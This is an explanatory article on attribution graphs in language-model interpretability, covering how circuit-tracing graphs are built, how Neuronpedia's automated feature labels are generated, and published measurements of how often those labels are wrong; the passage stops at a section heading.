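# Automated feature labels as the starting point for human annotation of attribution graphs

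## What is an attribution graph, and what does a person add to it?

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps that led a language model from one prompt to one output. Its nodes include small units inside the model that were active on the prompt, and its edges show the size of each node's direct effect on the others. A program computes the graph in seconds. A person then interprets it by picking out the nodes that matter, sorting them into groups and naming the groups. On Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting the insides of models, the person can start from short descriptions, written by another language model, that appear when they hover over a node. Some of these descriptions are wrong, and whether an error reaches the finished explanation depends on how the work is divided between the program and the person.

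The method dates from March 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the technique, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. The second paper's introductory example has become the standard test case. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The output would be the same whether the model reasoned from the unstated fact that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

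### From neurons to features

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position with a large collection of neurons. It is hard to follow the computation by reading individual neurons because most of them are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

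Researchers get around this by training a second network to imitate the MLP. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output, while a penalty or a hard limit in training keeps the number of active units small. These units are the features. With $x$ as the layer's input, a basic transcoder computes

$$a = f(W_{enc}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a$$

where $a$ lists the activations of all the features, $\hat{y}$ is the attempted copy of the layer's output, and $f$ sets negative or weak signals to zero. Each feature thus has an encoder vector, which fixes what switches it on, and a decoder vector, which is what it contributes when it is on. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, note that the list of features is often 32 times as long as the input, or longer. Only a tiny share of it is active at any moment, on the order of a hundred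 features per token in Ameisen and colleagues' models. A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, lets a feature write to the outputs of later MLP layers as well as its own, which shortens the chains that somebody has to follow afterwards.

Many features match something a person can recognise. Features in early layers tend to respond to a specific word or a family of similar words. Features in late layers tend to promote a specific output, and Ameisen and colleagues name them after that output. For example, a "say Austin" feature raises the probability of the token "Austin", whatever text precedes it. The features in between are more abstract and harder to name.

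Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. It copies the original only roughly. For an 18-layer research model, the version using their largest CLT (10 million features) produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded the easy cases. That is not accurate enough to explain any one answer, so they build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add back the exact difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's copy at every layer and position, and they hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt, but it may do so by a different mechanism. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and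 becomes less accurate away from it, and this is why they treat the graphs as hypotheses to test with experiments.

### What the program computes

The graph has four kinds of node: active features (each at a particular token position), the tokens of the prompt, the reconstruction errors that went back in, and the candidate outputs. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

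$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of the source on this prompt times the linear weight from source to target. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route by which the source's decoder output can reach the target's encoder without passing through another feature, either staying at its own position or riding along with attention to a later one. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5. The edge is then 2. (The numbers are invented.) Since everything nonlinear between features is frozen, the edges into the "Texas" feature sum to its total input before the activation threshold, and one can say exactly how much of that input came from where.

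Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph accounts for the information that moved from the "Dallas" position to the end of the sentence, but not for why the model attended to "Dallas". This matters little in the Dallas example, but in other cases it leaves out the main part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features for the token after "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. An extension by the OpenMOSS group adds nodes for attention, and Neuronpedia now generates such graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a Dallas–Austin graph among its examples.

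A feature can matter a great deal without touching the output directly, so the program also computes each node's *influence*. It takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix $A$, the total over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where the first term covers one-step paths, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. A node's influence is its entry in $B$ for the candidate outputs, averaged according to how probable each output is.

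Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, too many to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by influence. By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together carry about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This cuts nodes roughly tenfold and edges roughly 500-fold. They say the thresholds are arbitrary, and the choice has a large effect on what a reader sees. On one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, the default of 0.8 left 55, and 0.7 left 27.

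Pruned graphs can still be big. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) generated a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used a public CLT with about 2.5 million features, and at their threshold the graph contained 1,182 features.

### What a person adds

Up to this point, anyone who uses the same model, transcoder and settings should get the same graph. From here on, the result depends on the annotator, who decides which nodes to keep, which to group together, what to call each group, and how to interpret the graph as a whole.

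For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues examined the features one at a time and sorted them by hand into supernodes, which are named groups of features that play a single role in the graph, such as "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then wrote the circuit account, which explains in words how the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and how these combine with the capital features to produce "Austin". The model therefore takes the intermediate step through Texas, but it also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same two routes in Gemma-2-2B, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations.

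People usually group features because a graph contains many near-duplicates. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model has to complete an acronym for a name that includes the word "Digital", and three separate features respond to that word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the three go into one supernode. The grouping depends on what features do on the prompt, which can differ from what they generally represent. In another example, about Michael Jordan, they put a feature into the "Michael Jordan" supernode although it activates more strongly on the word "synergy", because its link to Jordan was what mattered on this prompt. They look for groups whose members promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction, but they have no fixed procedure. They tried clustering the features automatically, found no method that covered all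 the groupings they needed, and describe the process as "inherently somewhat subjective".

A feature's label describes what the feature does across all kinds of text, while a supernode's name describes its job in one graph. An annotator who uses the label as the supernode's name assumes that the two descriptions match.

Once the annotator has grouped features into supernodes, the program computes the edges between them. The edge from one supernode to another is a weighted average, over the features in the target supernode, of the input each receives from the whole source supernode. The grouping therefore affects the arrows in the final diagram, but renaming a supernode does not change their thickness. Still, most readers will see nothing of the features except these names. In "Texas promotes say Austin", for example, the annotator chose the names "Texas" and "say Austin", and the program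 computed the edge that "promotes" describes.

### The steps in the interface

Anthropic (2025) released the method as open-source software on 29 May 2025, with Neuronpedia hosting a version that runs in a web browser. The software is the circuit-tracer library that Hanna and colleagues describe. Their interface has one pane for the whole graph, one for the strongest connections into and out of the current node, one for the evidence about the current feature (the texts that activate it most, and the output tokens it promotes and suppresses), and one for the subgraph that the annotator is putting together. The package's documentation page, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, lists the controls, and the work goes roughly like this:

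1. Click on a node to select it, which brings up its connections and its evidence.
2. Hold Ctrl (or Cmd) and click to pin the node, which adds it to the subgraph.
3. With the node still selected, click "Edit" to write a label for it.
4. Hold G and click on several pinned nodes to merge them into a supernode.
5. Click on the text below the supernode to give it a name.

Neuronpedia displays an automated label, written by a language model, when the user hovers over a feature (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). This is the annotator's starting label. The annotator can correct it in step 3, but that step is optional, so a node can go into a group with its starting label unchanged and its example texts unread. The page's URL stores the finished subgraph, so anyone who opens the link sees the annotator's choice of nodes, groups and names.

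### Completeness and replacement

Two scores measure how much of the computation a chosen subgraph covers. When a node is left out of the subgraph, the program adds its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position, as the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues describes for pruning. Both scores therefore count that contribution as unexplained.

Birardi and Paulo describe *completeness* as the fraction of the edges into the subgraph's nodes that come from grouped features, with each edge weighted by its influence on the output. *Replacement* is the fraction of the influence from input tokens to output that flows through grouped features. A path that passes through grouped features for only some of its steps still counts partially toward completeness, but it doesn't count toward replacement.

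A toy example shows how completeness and the replacement score differ. In a chain of three links from a token to the output, where every node gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from errors, completeness is 0.8. The replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because it measures the share of influence that traces all the way back to the token. Real graphs show the same pattern. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues built one graph from a CLT and one from ordinary transcoders, whose paths tend to be longer. Completeness was nearly equal, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the transcoders, but the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the transcoders.

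Birardi and Paulo compare their automated grouping with a human-annotated graph from Neuronpedia for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they report that the human-annotated graph has 21 pinned features in five named supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. This means that most of the input to the nodes in the diagram is accounted for, but less than a third of the influence from the prompt to "Austin" passes through the five supernodes.

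A good annotation can have a low replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure the coverage of their own simplified diagrams, reasoning that a good diagram often leaves out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt. For judging labels, the more serious limitation is that both scores depend only on the edges and on which nodes the annotator kept, not on the text on the nodes. If somebody swapped the names "Texas" and "capital" on the human-annotated graph, it would still score 0.70 and 0.30.

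The Dallas graph is relatively small. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) found an average of 33.7 features in 6.6 groups across 15 human-annotated Gemma-2-2B graphs that come with circuit-tracer.

Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating a graph takes a researcher one to two hours, and Birardi and Paulo estimate about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. Both groups took their figures from earlier accounts by people who do this work, and neither timed anyone. Even Lindsey and colleagues, who invented the method and know its interface best, got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Spread over the 1,182 features in Birardi and Paulo's graph, two hours would leave about six seconds for each, which is enough to read a label of a few words but not to read through a feature's example texts.

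## Where does the text on a graph node come from?

An automated label usually exists before the graph it appears in. Neuronpedia uses a language model to label a transcoder's features in bulk, stores the labels on the features' own pages, and displays them in any graph where those features are active. The labelling model receives only a sample of the feature's activations on other texts and, in some methods, a list of the outputs the feature promotes. It has no access to the annotator's prompt or the graph's edges.

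A feature's label can depend heavily on how that evidence is laid out. When Lin announced a new labelling method in June 2025, he used feature 14110 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B as an example. The older method had produced the label "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the labelling model, and the new one produced "say 8".

### The raw evidence

Both methods start from a record of how strongly each feature responds to each token in a set of passages. For the Gemma-2-2B transcoders, which have 16,384 features per layer, Neuronpedia ran the model on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each (about 3.1 million tokens) from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. The record shows which passages activate a given feature most.

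The outputs that a feature promotes come from the weights alone. Let $d$ be the feature's decoder vector, and let $W_U$ be the matrix that turns the model's final internal state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside a final normalisation step, the feature's direct effect on those scores is

$$\Delta = W_U\, d$$

and the largest entries of $\Delta$ are its "top positive logits". This calculation ignores whatever the feature does by way of later layers, so it tends to be more informative for features near the end of the model than for those near the start.

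### The older method: tokens with numbers attached

The older method, `oai_token-act-pair`, adapts a technique for labelling individual neurons that OpenAI's interpretability team published in 2023 (Bills et al.). *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how a second language model receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation on each one, then writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the method rescales the activations to a fixed range such as 0 to 10, and that showing the labelling model more than five to ten of the most strongly activating passages helps little.

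This format could go wrong on feature 14110. Suppose a passage contains a citation ending in "p. 8" and the feature peaks on the full stop. The labelling model would receive something like "p" 3, "." 10, "8" 0 (the numbers are invented). The high number draws attention to the full stop and its surroundings, which look like a citation, while the "8", the token that all the passages have in common, has a zero next to it.

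*Circuit Insights* also says that, as far as its authors know, nobody has documented Neuronpedia's exact procedure in detail. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page provides some documentation. It names the setting, links to the code and credits Lin with adapting the method to new models. The page also shows the style of the labels, such as "phrases and instances related to small and medium-sized businesses", and that the choice of labelling model matters. For one feature in the older Gemma-2B, GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations", while GPT-4o-mini wrote "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations".

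The method's main limitation is that it labels a feature using only what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes automated labelling pipelines as generally working this way, and proposes descriptions that also draw on a feature's outputs. The limitation is serious for attribution graphs because many of the features closest to the answer are "say X" features, which matter because of what they promote.

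### The June 2025 method, step by step

Neuronpedia first tried a patch. In May 2025 it kept the token–activation pairs, added the promoted outputs and asked for shorter answers, as Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* records. The method that Lin announced in June, `np_max-act-logits`, drops the pairs and gives the labelling model several lists instead. Putting his account together with the settings in Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, it works like this:

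1. Take the passages that activate the feature most, and cut each one down to 24 tokens around the peak.
2. List the token at the peak of each passage.
3. Make a separate list of the tokens that come immediately after the peaks.
4. Add the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.
5. Ask the labelling model to find a pattern. If the tokens after the peaks share one, it should answer "say" followed by the pattern.
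6. Demand brevity, with examples of concise answers and of padding to avoid, then clean up the answer and store it.

The prompt seems to present the lists as numbered options, since one stored label, written by OpenAI's o3, begins "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms".

Lin's three examples each rely on a different part of this method. For feature 5943 in layer 21, the older method had described a mixture of locations, political words and code. The promoted outputs were all cities, so the new label is "cities". For feature 11060 in the same layer, the new label is mainly an improvement in length, replacing 23 words with "sounds". For feature 14110, the label came from the list in step 3, where every token was "8".

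The "say 8" label implies that the feature promotes the output "8", but Lin notes that the top promoted outputs were unrelated to the number. The label is therefore based on what came next in the stored passages, not on any measured effect on the model's output. It may still be right, since five more layers follow layer 20 and the feature could raise the probability of "8" through them. Steering the feature would be one way to test this.

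### Which features have which kind of label

In June 2025 Neuronpedia used the new method to label features in layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders, the last ten of the model's 26 layers. Those labels became the default hover text in graphs. Neuronpedia did not run the method on the first sixteen layers, which have about 262,000 features in total.

Graphs probably showed the older labels for those layers. Lin's announcement doesn't specify this, but Neuronpedia's page for a layer 8 feature still lists an older label ("code snippets"). By July 2026 the page also had a second label, "code", from `np_max-act`. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, this simpler version of the June method gives the labelling model the top activating tokens and texts but leaves out the promoted outputs.

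The two methods can give an annotator very different starting points. For another layer 8 feature, Neuronpedia lists "negative statements about gay people" from the older method and "without" from `np_max-act`. An annotator would look for a topic after reading the first label and for a single word after reading the second.

Some features in the later layers also lacked newer labels. In December 2025, Neuronpedia's page for feature 14864 in layer 20 had only an older label, a generated statement that there was too much noise to be sure of anything. Where a feature has both an older and a newer label, the two can differ as much as they do in layer 8. For example, Neuronpedia labels another layer 20 feature both "phrases describing the relationship between two or more people or things" and 'say "one"'.

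Neuronpedia kept the division between early and late layers for some of the dictionaries it added afterwards. In a public CLT for Gemma-2-2B, a layer 5 feature has an `np_max-act` label ("of"), while a layer 22 feature has an `np_max-act-logits` label ("Code licensing information"). Alibaba's Qwen3-4B became available for graphs in August 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). In that model, a layer 19 feature has the simpler kind of label and a layer 25 feature has the fuller kind, so the switch appears to fall between those layers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote all four labels.

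This division makes sense if early features mostly detect words and late features mostly promote them. It works less well in the middle of a model, where a feature may do some of both. If a feature below the switch promotes a particular output, the labelling model doesn't get the list that would reveal it.

For the transcoders of Gemma 3, Google's next generation of small models, Neuronpedia uses a third labelling method. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* describes it as having fewer instructions and examples and relying more on the intelligence of the labelling model. The method uses much the same evidence as the June 2025 one. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, features in layer 5 and a feature in layer 40 have these labels, so the early layers no longer seem to get a reduced method. The labelling model is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model.

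Some labels stored on Neuronpedia contain the labelling model's entire reasoning, which reveals more about this prompt than Neuronpedia probably intended. One contains the prompt's rules: write 3 to 20 words, be specific, don't open with "This neuron detects", and don't mention "tokens" or "patterns".

Another example, on Neuronpedia, shows how a model arrived at a label. The model had ten peak tokens and the token that followed each one, including "Importance" followed by "of", "Kill" by "a", "Brief" by "History" and "Silence" by "of". It identified titles in the excerpts, including *The Importance of Being Earnest* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*. It then checked the promoted outputs, which included "of", "quiero" and "Sincerely", and judged that most of them didn't fit. After trying about a dozen phrasings, it chose "famous titles and their continuation".

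That answer is reasonable, but it rests on little evidence. Ten excerpts of 24 tokens total 240 tokens, while the full record for this family of transcoders covers 238,145 passages of up to 512 tokens each, or up to 122 million tokens. The excerpts also come from the top of the feature's activation range, so they don't show what the feature does when it is only moderately active. *Circuit Insights* describes an alternative called MaxAct\*, which draws 15 examples at random from the 1,000 strongest activations, so it covers somewhat more of the range.

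Some features have no label. In January 2026, for example, Neuronpedia was still finishing the labels for some Gemma 3 models. Other models have needed their own labeling prompt. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that existing methods gave unhelpful labels like "snippets of code" for an OpenAI model trained only on Python, so they wrote a prompt for Python code that produced labels like "for loop and its iterable".

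### How Anthropic labelled its own features

Neuronpedia describes `np_max-act-logits` as an attempt to replicate the automated labelling that Anthropic used for the features in its attribution graphs papers. But Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic write that they interpreted and labelled the individual features in their graph manually. They add in a note that they sometimes started from their automated pipeline's labels, but generally found human labels more reliable. The note gives no figures for how often they did this or how much more reliable the human labels were.

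They say they might use three kinds of evidence to label an abstract feature in the middle layers: the contexts in which it is active, the outputs it promotes and suppresses, and the other features it connects to. Neuronpedia's labelling model receives at most the active contexts and the promoted outputs. A person with the graph open can also check what feeds into a node and what it feeds into, and revise the label accordingly.

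For arithmetic, the researchers went further and plotted each relevant feature's activity over all two-digit addition problems to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The plots describe a feature completely within that domain, so nobody has to guess from a handful of examples, but the researchers still assigned the labels by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues say that even imperfect labels for the abstract features let them find significant structure in the graphs. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use Neuronpedia, but these researchers had looked at the underlying evidence themselves. Someone who reads only the labels might not find the same structure.

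### What the graph file records

A graph on Neuronpedia is a file in JSON, a structured text format. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires seven fields for each node. Six of them identify the node, for instance by its layer, token position and type. The seventh, `clerp`, holds the label, which can be any string of text. The example in the specification is "my label for this feature".

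The specification has no field for who or what wrote that string, when they wrote it, or whether anyone checked it. The closest field, the optional `creator_name`, names the person or group that triggered the generation of the graph. Another optional entry describes the software that generated it. The supernodes are stored separately, with the saved state of the subgraph, in a plain list whose contents the specification does not define. A person's label and a machine's label therefore look the same in the file. Neuronpedia's public menu also mixes the two sources, offering Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside graphs for Gemma-2-2B.

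If the graph's file links its nodes to Neuronpedia's feature pages, a reader can often use those pages to learn more about where a node's text came from. Each page lists the stored labels with the method and the model that produced them, and one such page also says "Triggered by @bot". If the text on the node matches a stored label word for word, a machine almost certainly wrote it. If it differs, a person may have edited it, but it could also come from a language model that the uploader ran, or from an automated label that Neuronpedia has since replaced. This comparison is impossible when the uploader hosts the feature data independently, because the format for that data has fields for example texts and for promoted and suppressed outputs, but none for labels.

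Even a perfect match between a node's text and the automated label doesn't show whether an annotator checked the label, which is the more important question. An annotator who reads twenty example texts, decides that "say 8" is correct and keeps it produces the same file as one who never opened the feature's page.

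## How often are the labels wrong, and what do their makers say?

When Lin announced Neuronpedia's new labelling method in June 2025, he conceded that "there are many times when auto-interp fails to accurately label a feature". Auto-interp, short for automated interpretability, means using a language model to write the labels. He gave no figure, and there seems to be no published error rate for the exact labels in Neuronpedia's graphs. The closest measurements are for similar features in the same family of models. In one, three experts judged that the labels fit about half of the features. That figure is rough, and most failures came from features with no clear pattern to describe.

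### What the developers concede

According to Lin, labels are meant to let a person understand a feature quickly, without reading the texts that activate it or the outputs it promotes. So the people who rely most on a label haven't seen the evidence that would reveal a mistake in it.

Lin also says the new method may miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it pushes for very short answers and often gives the labelling model lists of tokens instead of full passages. His team had not yet found an example of this, and he asks readers to send one. He doesn't describe any systematic search, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

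Lin's three before-and-after cases differ in how wrong the old label was. The change from "citation numbers" to "say 8" corrected both the subject and the role. The label that became "cities" had mixed several subjects. The one that became "sounds" was probably close, since Lin calls its extra detail unnecessary and only "somewhat inaccurate". Lin chose these cases to show the advantages of the new method, so we can't infer from them how often the old one failed.

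The "cities" label may also mislead, because it is based on the outputs that the feature promotes. Someone who sees "cities" on a node could easily assume that the feature responds to cities in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues would call the feature "say a city" if its main role was promoting cities. The old label was clumsy, but it may have been a fair description of the texts that activate the feature.

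Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic preferred human labels to those from their own pipeline, but a human label can also describe only part of what a feature responds to. For example, one feature in their "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to "synergy". A label like "synergy" would have been accurate in general but misleading in that graph.

Patel and colleagues, who generate their own labels, concede that human interpreters use far more than the texts that activate a feature, including the prompt and the surrounding features in the graph. Their labelling model receives the prompt but not the surrounding features.

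### Four scores for one label

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, scored Neuronpedia's labels on samples of 1,000 randomly chosen features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but learn to reproduce their own input instead of an MLP layer's output. GPT-4o mini acted as the judge. Each label got four scores between 0 and 1:

- Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough to activate the feature on purpose. The judge writes new texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's response to these with its response to ordinary texts.
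- Responsiveness uses existing texts. The judge rates whether each one contains the concept in the label, and the score is high if the texts that contain it activate the feature more than the texts that don't.
- Purity uses the same ratings to check whether the feature's strongest activations are reserved for that concept.
- Faithfulness tests the feature's effect on the output. The researchers set the feature to a range of positive and negative values, let the model continue 50 texts, and have the judge look for the concept in the continuations.

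The clarity score is

$$\text{clarity} = |2P - 1|$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs, each with one text written to fit the label and one ordinary text, in which the written text activates the feature more strongly. If the label is useless, $P$ is about 0.5 and clarity is about 0. For faithfulness, let $R_0$ be the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is off, and let $R_{max}$ be the highest share at any setting. Then

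$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

with a minimum of 0. For instance, if 10% of continuations mention trouble with the feature off and 28% do at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.9, or 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels with labels they made using the MaxAct\* method, for one dictionary of 16,384 features and another of 65,536.

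| Labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,384 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16,384 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,536 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,536 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Leaving ties aside, a clarity of 0.43 means that a text written to fit Neuronpedia's label activated the feature more strongly than an ordinary text about 72% of the time. For the larger dictionary, it was about 65%. A worthless label would give 50%. Responsiveness is higher because it is an easier test. Many labels name something that is present when the feature is active, but they aren't specific enough for someone to write a new text that activates it.

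MaxAct\* outscores Neuronpedia's labels partly because Puri and colleagues used FADE's own results to help tune their prompts. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is also imperfect. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o in 79% of the cases where GPT-4o rated a concept as clearly present. These scores also don't apply directly to the labels that people now see in graphs, because the features tested aren't transcoder features. In addition, Puri and colleagues say the Neuronpedia labels came from a method that uses the strongest activating texts, not the later method that adds promoted outputs.

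The drop in clarity for the larger dictionary could matter for attribution graphs. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate label that would still activate a feature in the small dictionary fails to activate the intended feature in the large one. The public CLT that Birardi and Paulo used has about 2.5 million features over 26 layers, or roughly 96,000 per layer. If the trend continues to that size, its features should be even harder to label precisely, but Puri and colleagues did not test a CLT.

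Better labelling models improve clarity, but only up to a point. With the MaxAct\* approach, clarity rose from 0.39 with a very small Llama model to 0.58 with GPT-4o mini and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Giving the labelling model 50 activating texts instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60.

Faithfulness hardly differs between the two labelling methods. The highest score, 0.29, came from the crudest method, which just lists the ten outputs that a feature promotes most. Neuronpedia's labels and MaxAct\* both scored 0.21 in the same comparison, though MaxAct\* did better than the list on the other three scores. Neuronpedia's June 2025 method includes the promoted outputs in its evidence, so its labels might have higher faithfulness, but nobody seems to have run FADE on them.

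### Two labels that were simply wrong

Averages like these mix vague labels with false ones. Puri and colleagues also inspected individual features and found that two of Neuronpedia's labels described the wrong thing.

Feature 9295 in the smaller dictionary was labeled "The presence of JavaScript code segments or functions". It actually responds to nonsense strings of the kind people type by hitting keys at random. The outputs it promotes include "asdf" and similar strings, which alone would have been enough to cast doubt on the label.

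Neuronpedia labelled feature 3286 in the larger dictionary "function definitions in a programming context", although the feature responds to line breaks. Puri and colleagues' own method also failed, producing "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". They had split their texts into sentences and discarded the line breaks, so the labelling model received only unrelated sentences and inferred a pattern from them. That doesn't explain Neuronpedia's error, because its page for the feature displayed the right activations beside the wrong label, and someone who opened the page could have caught the mistake in a few seconds.

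### When the feature has no pattern

A label can be poor because the labelling model overlooked a pattern in the feature or because the feature has no pattern to find. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for distinguishing these cases and applies it to 16,384 sparse autoencoder features in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each independently wrote a label for every feature. The GPT-4o mini and Gemini labels came from Neuronpedia. Each label got three scores. The *detection* score measures how well a judge model, given the label, can tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. The *fuzz* score measures whether the judge can tell correctly highlighted tokens from randomly highlighted ones. The *embedding* score compares numerical representations of the label and the passages, so it needs no judge.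 The passages came from all four quarters of the activation range, so they included weak activations as well as strong ones.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features by hand into five categories, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The table gives the range across the three researchers.

| Category | What it means | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
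| Well-explained | The labels match the activating texts | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | The activating texts share no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared word part or spelling | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 1.5–4.5% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary point | 0.1–0.3% |

According to these figures, most of the failures come from the dictionary. The labelling models missed an existing pattern in only 5% to 9% of features. A better prompt wouldn't help with the much larger noisy group, because any confident label for those features would be wrong.

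I would not lean on the exact percentages, however.

 

Each researcher placed only about 90 to 110 features in a final category by hand, and the tool had steered them toward ambiguous ones. Kim and colleagues checked the results against a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones, the researchers' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of those judgements scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The researchers disagreed mainly about how strictly to separate well-explained features from noisy ones, and the estimate of "about half" depends on that boundary.

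Some of the features judged noisy may not be. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features and features best described by their outputs may need a category of their own. A "say X" feature can activate on texts that have little in common except what comes next, so an expert who looks only for a pattern in the activating texts could dismiss it as noise.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by score thresholds alone. This method classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well-explained and put only 10% in the right category. The human researchers identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

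People also made mistakes, particularly if they read the labels first. One researcher read the summary "missing" for feature 10361, looked for it in the texts, found few matches and rejected the labels. On a closer look, the researcher found the pattern in paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two other features. The two researchers who formed a view from the texts before reading the labels didn't have this problem.

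### What a detection score does not show

The highest scores come from Patel and colleagues, who tested individual labels on transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B attribution graphs. GPT-5 mini wrote these labels from five activating texts, the outputs that the feature promotes and suppresses, and the prompt. The tests used two kinds of matching:

- In the first, a judge model sees the evidence about one feature and ten candidate labels, and has to pick the one that belongs to it. It was right 79.9% of the time, against 10% by chance.
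- In the second, the judge sees one label and ten texts, and has to pick the five that activate the feature. It got 85.4% right, against 50% by chance.

The true error rate could be higher or lower than the 20% one might infer from the first figure. Graphs contain many near-duplicate features, so a judge may reject a good label because another candidate fits just as well. A judge may also accept a wrong label. If a feature responds only to cities in Texas, the label "cities" is too broad, but a judge will still pick it easily when the other nine candidates are about verbs, punctuation and sport.

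The tests also use a feature's top activating texts, the same kind of evidence the label came from. A label that describes those texts well will score well, even if the feature does something else at the moderate activations that often occur in a graph. Neither test changes the feature's activation and observes the output, so a high score doesn't show that the feature has the effect its label implies.

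Patel and colleagues' sample labels for the Dallas prompt include one that no test of this kind would flag, "capital (economics)". They checked the feature's activating texts and found mostly the word "capital" in economic and social contexts, so the label accurately describes the feature's usual behaviour. But in this prompt, "capital" means the capital of a state. Either the feature responds to the word regardless of its sense, or the model briefly activates the wrong sense. The label doesn't tell the annotator what the feature is doing in this graph.

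Labels can score well even when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that label scores were similar for trained models and for models with random weights. A random network still receives different numbers for different words, so a dictionary trained on it can probably find features that respond to particular words, and a labelling model can describe those features accurately. A good score is therefore evidence that a label correctly describes when a feature is active, but not that the feature is part of a computation the model learned. In an attribution graph, evidence for the latter has to come from the edges and from experiments.

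### Why nearby text can mislead

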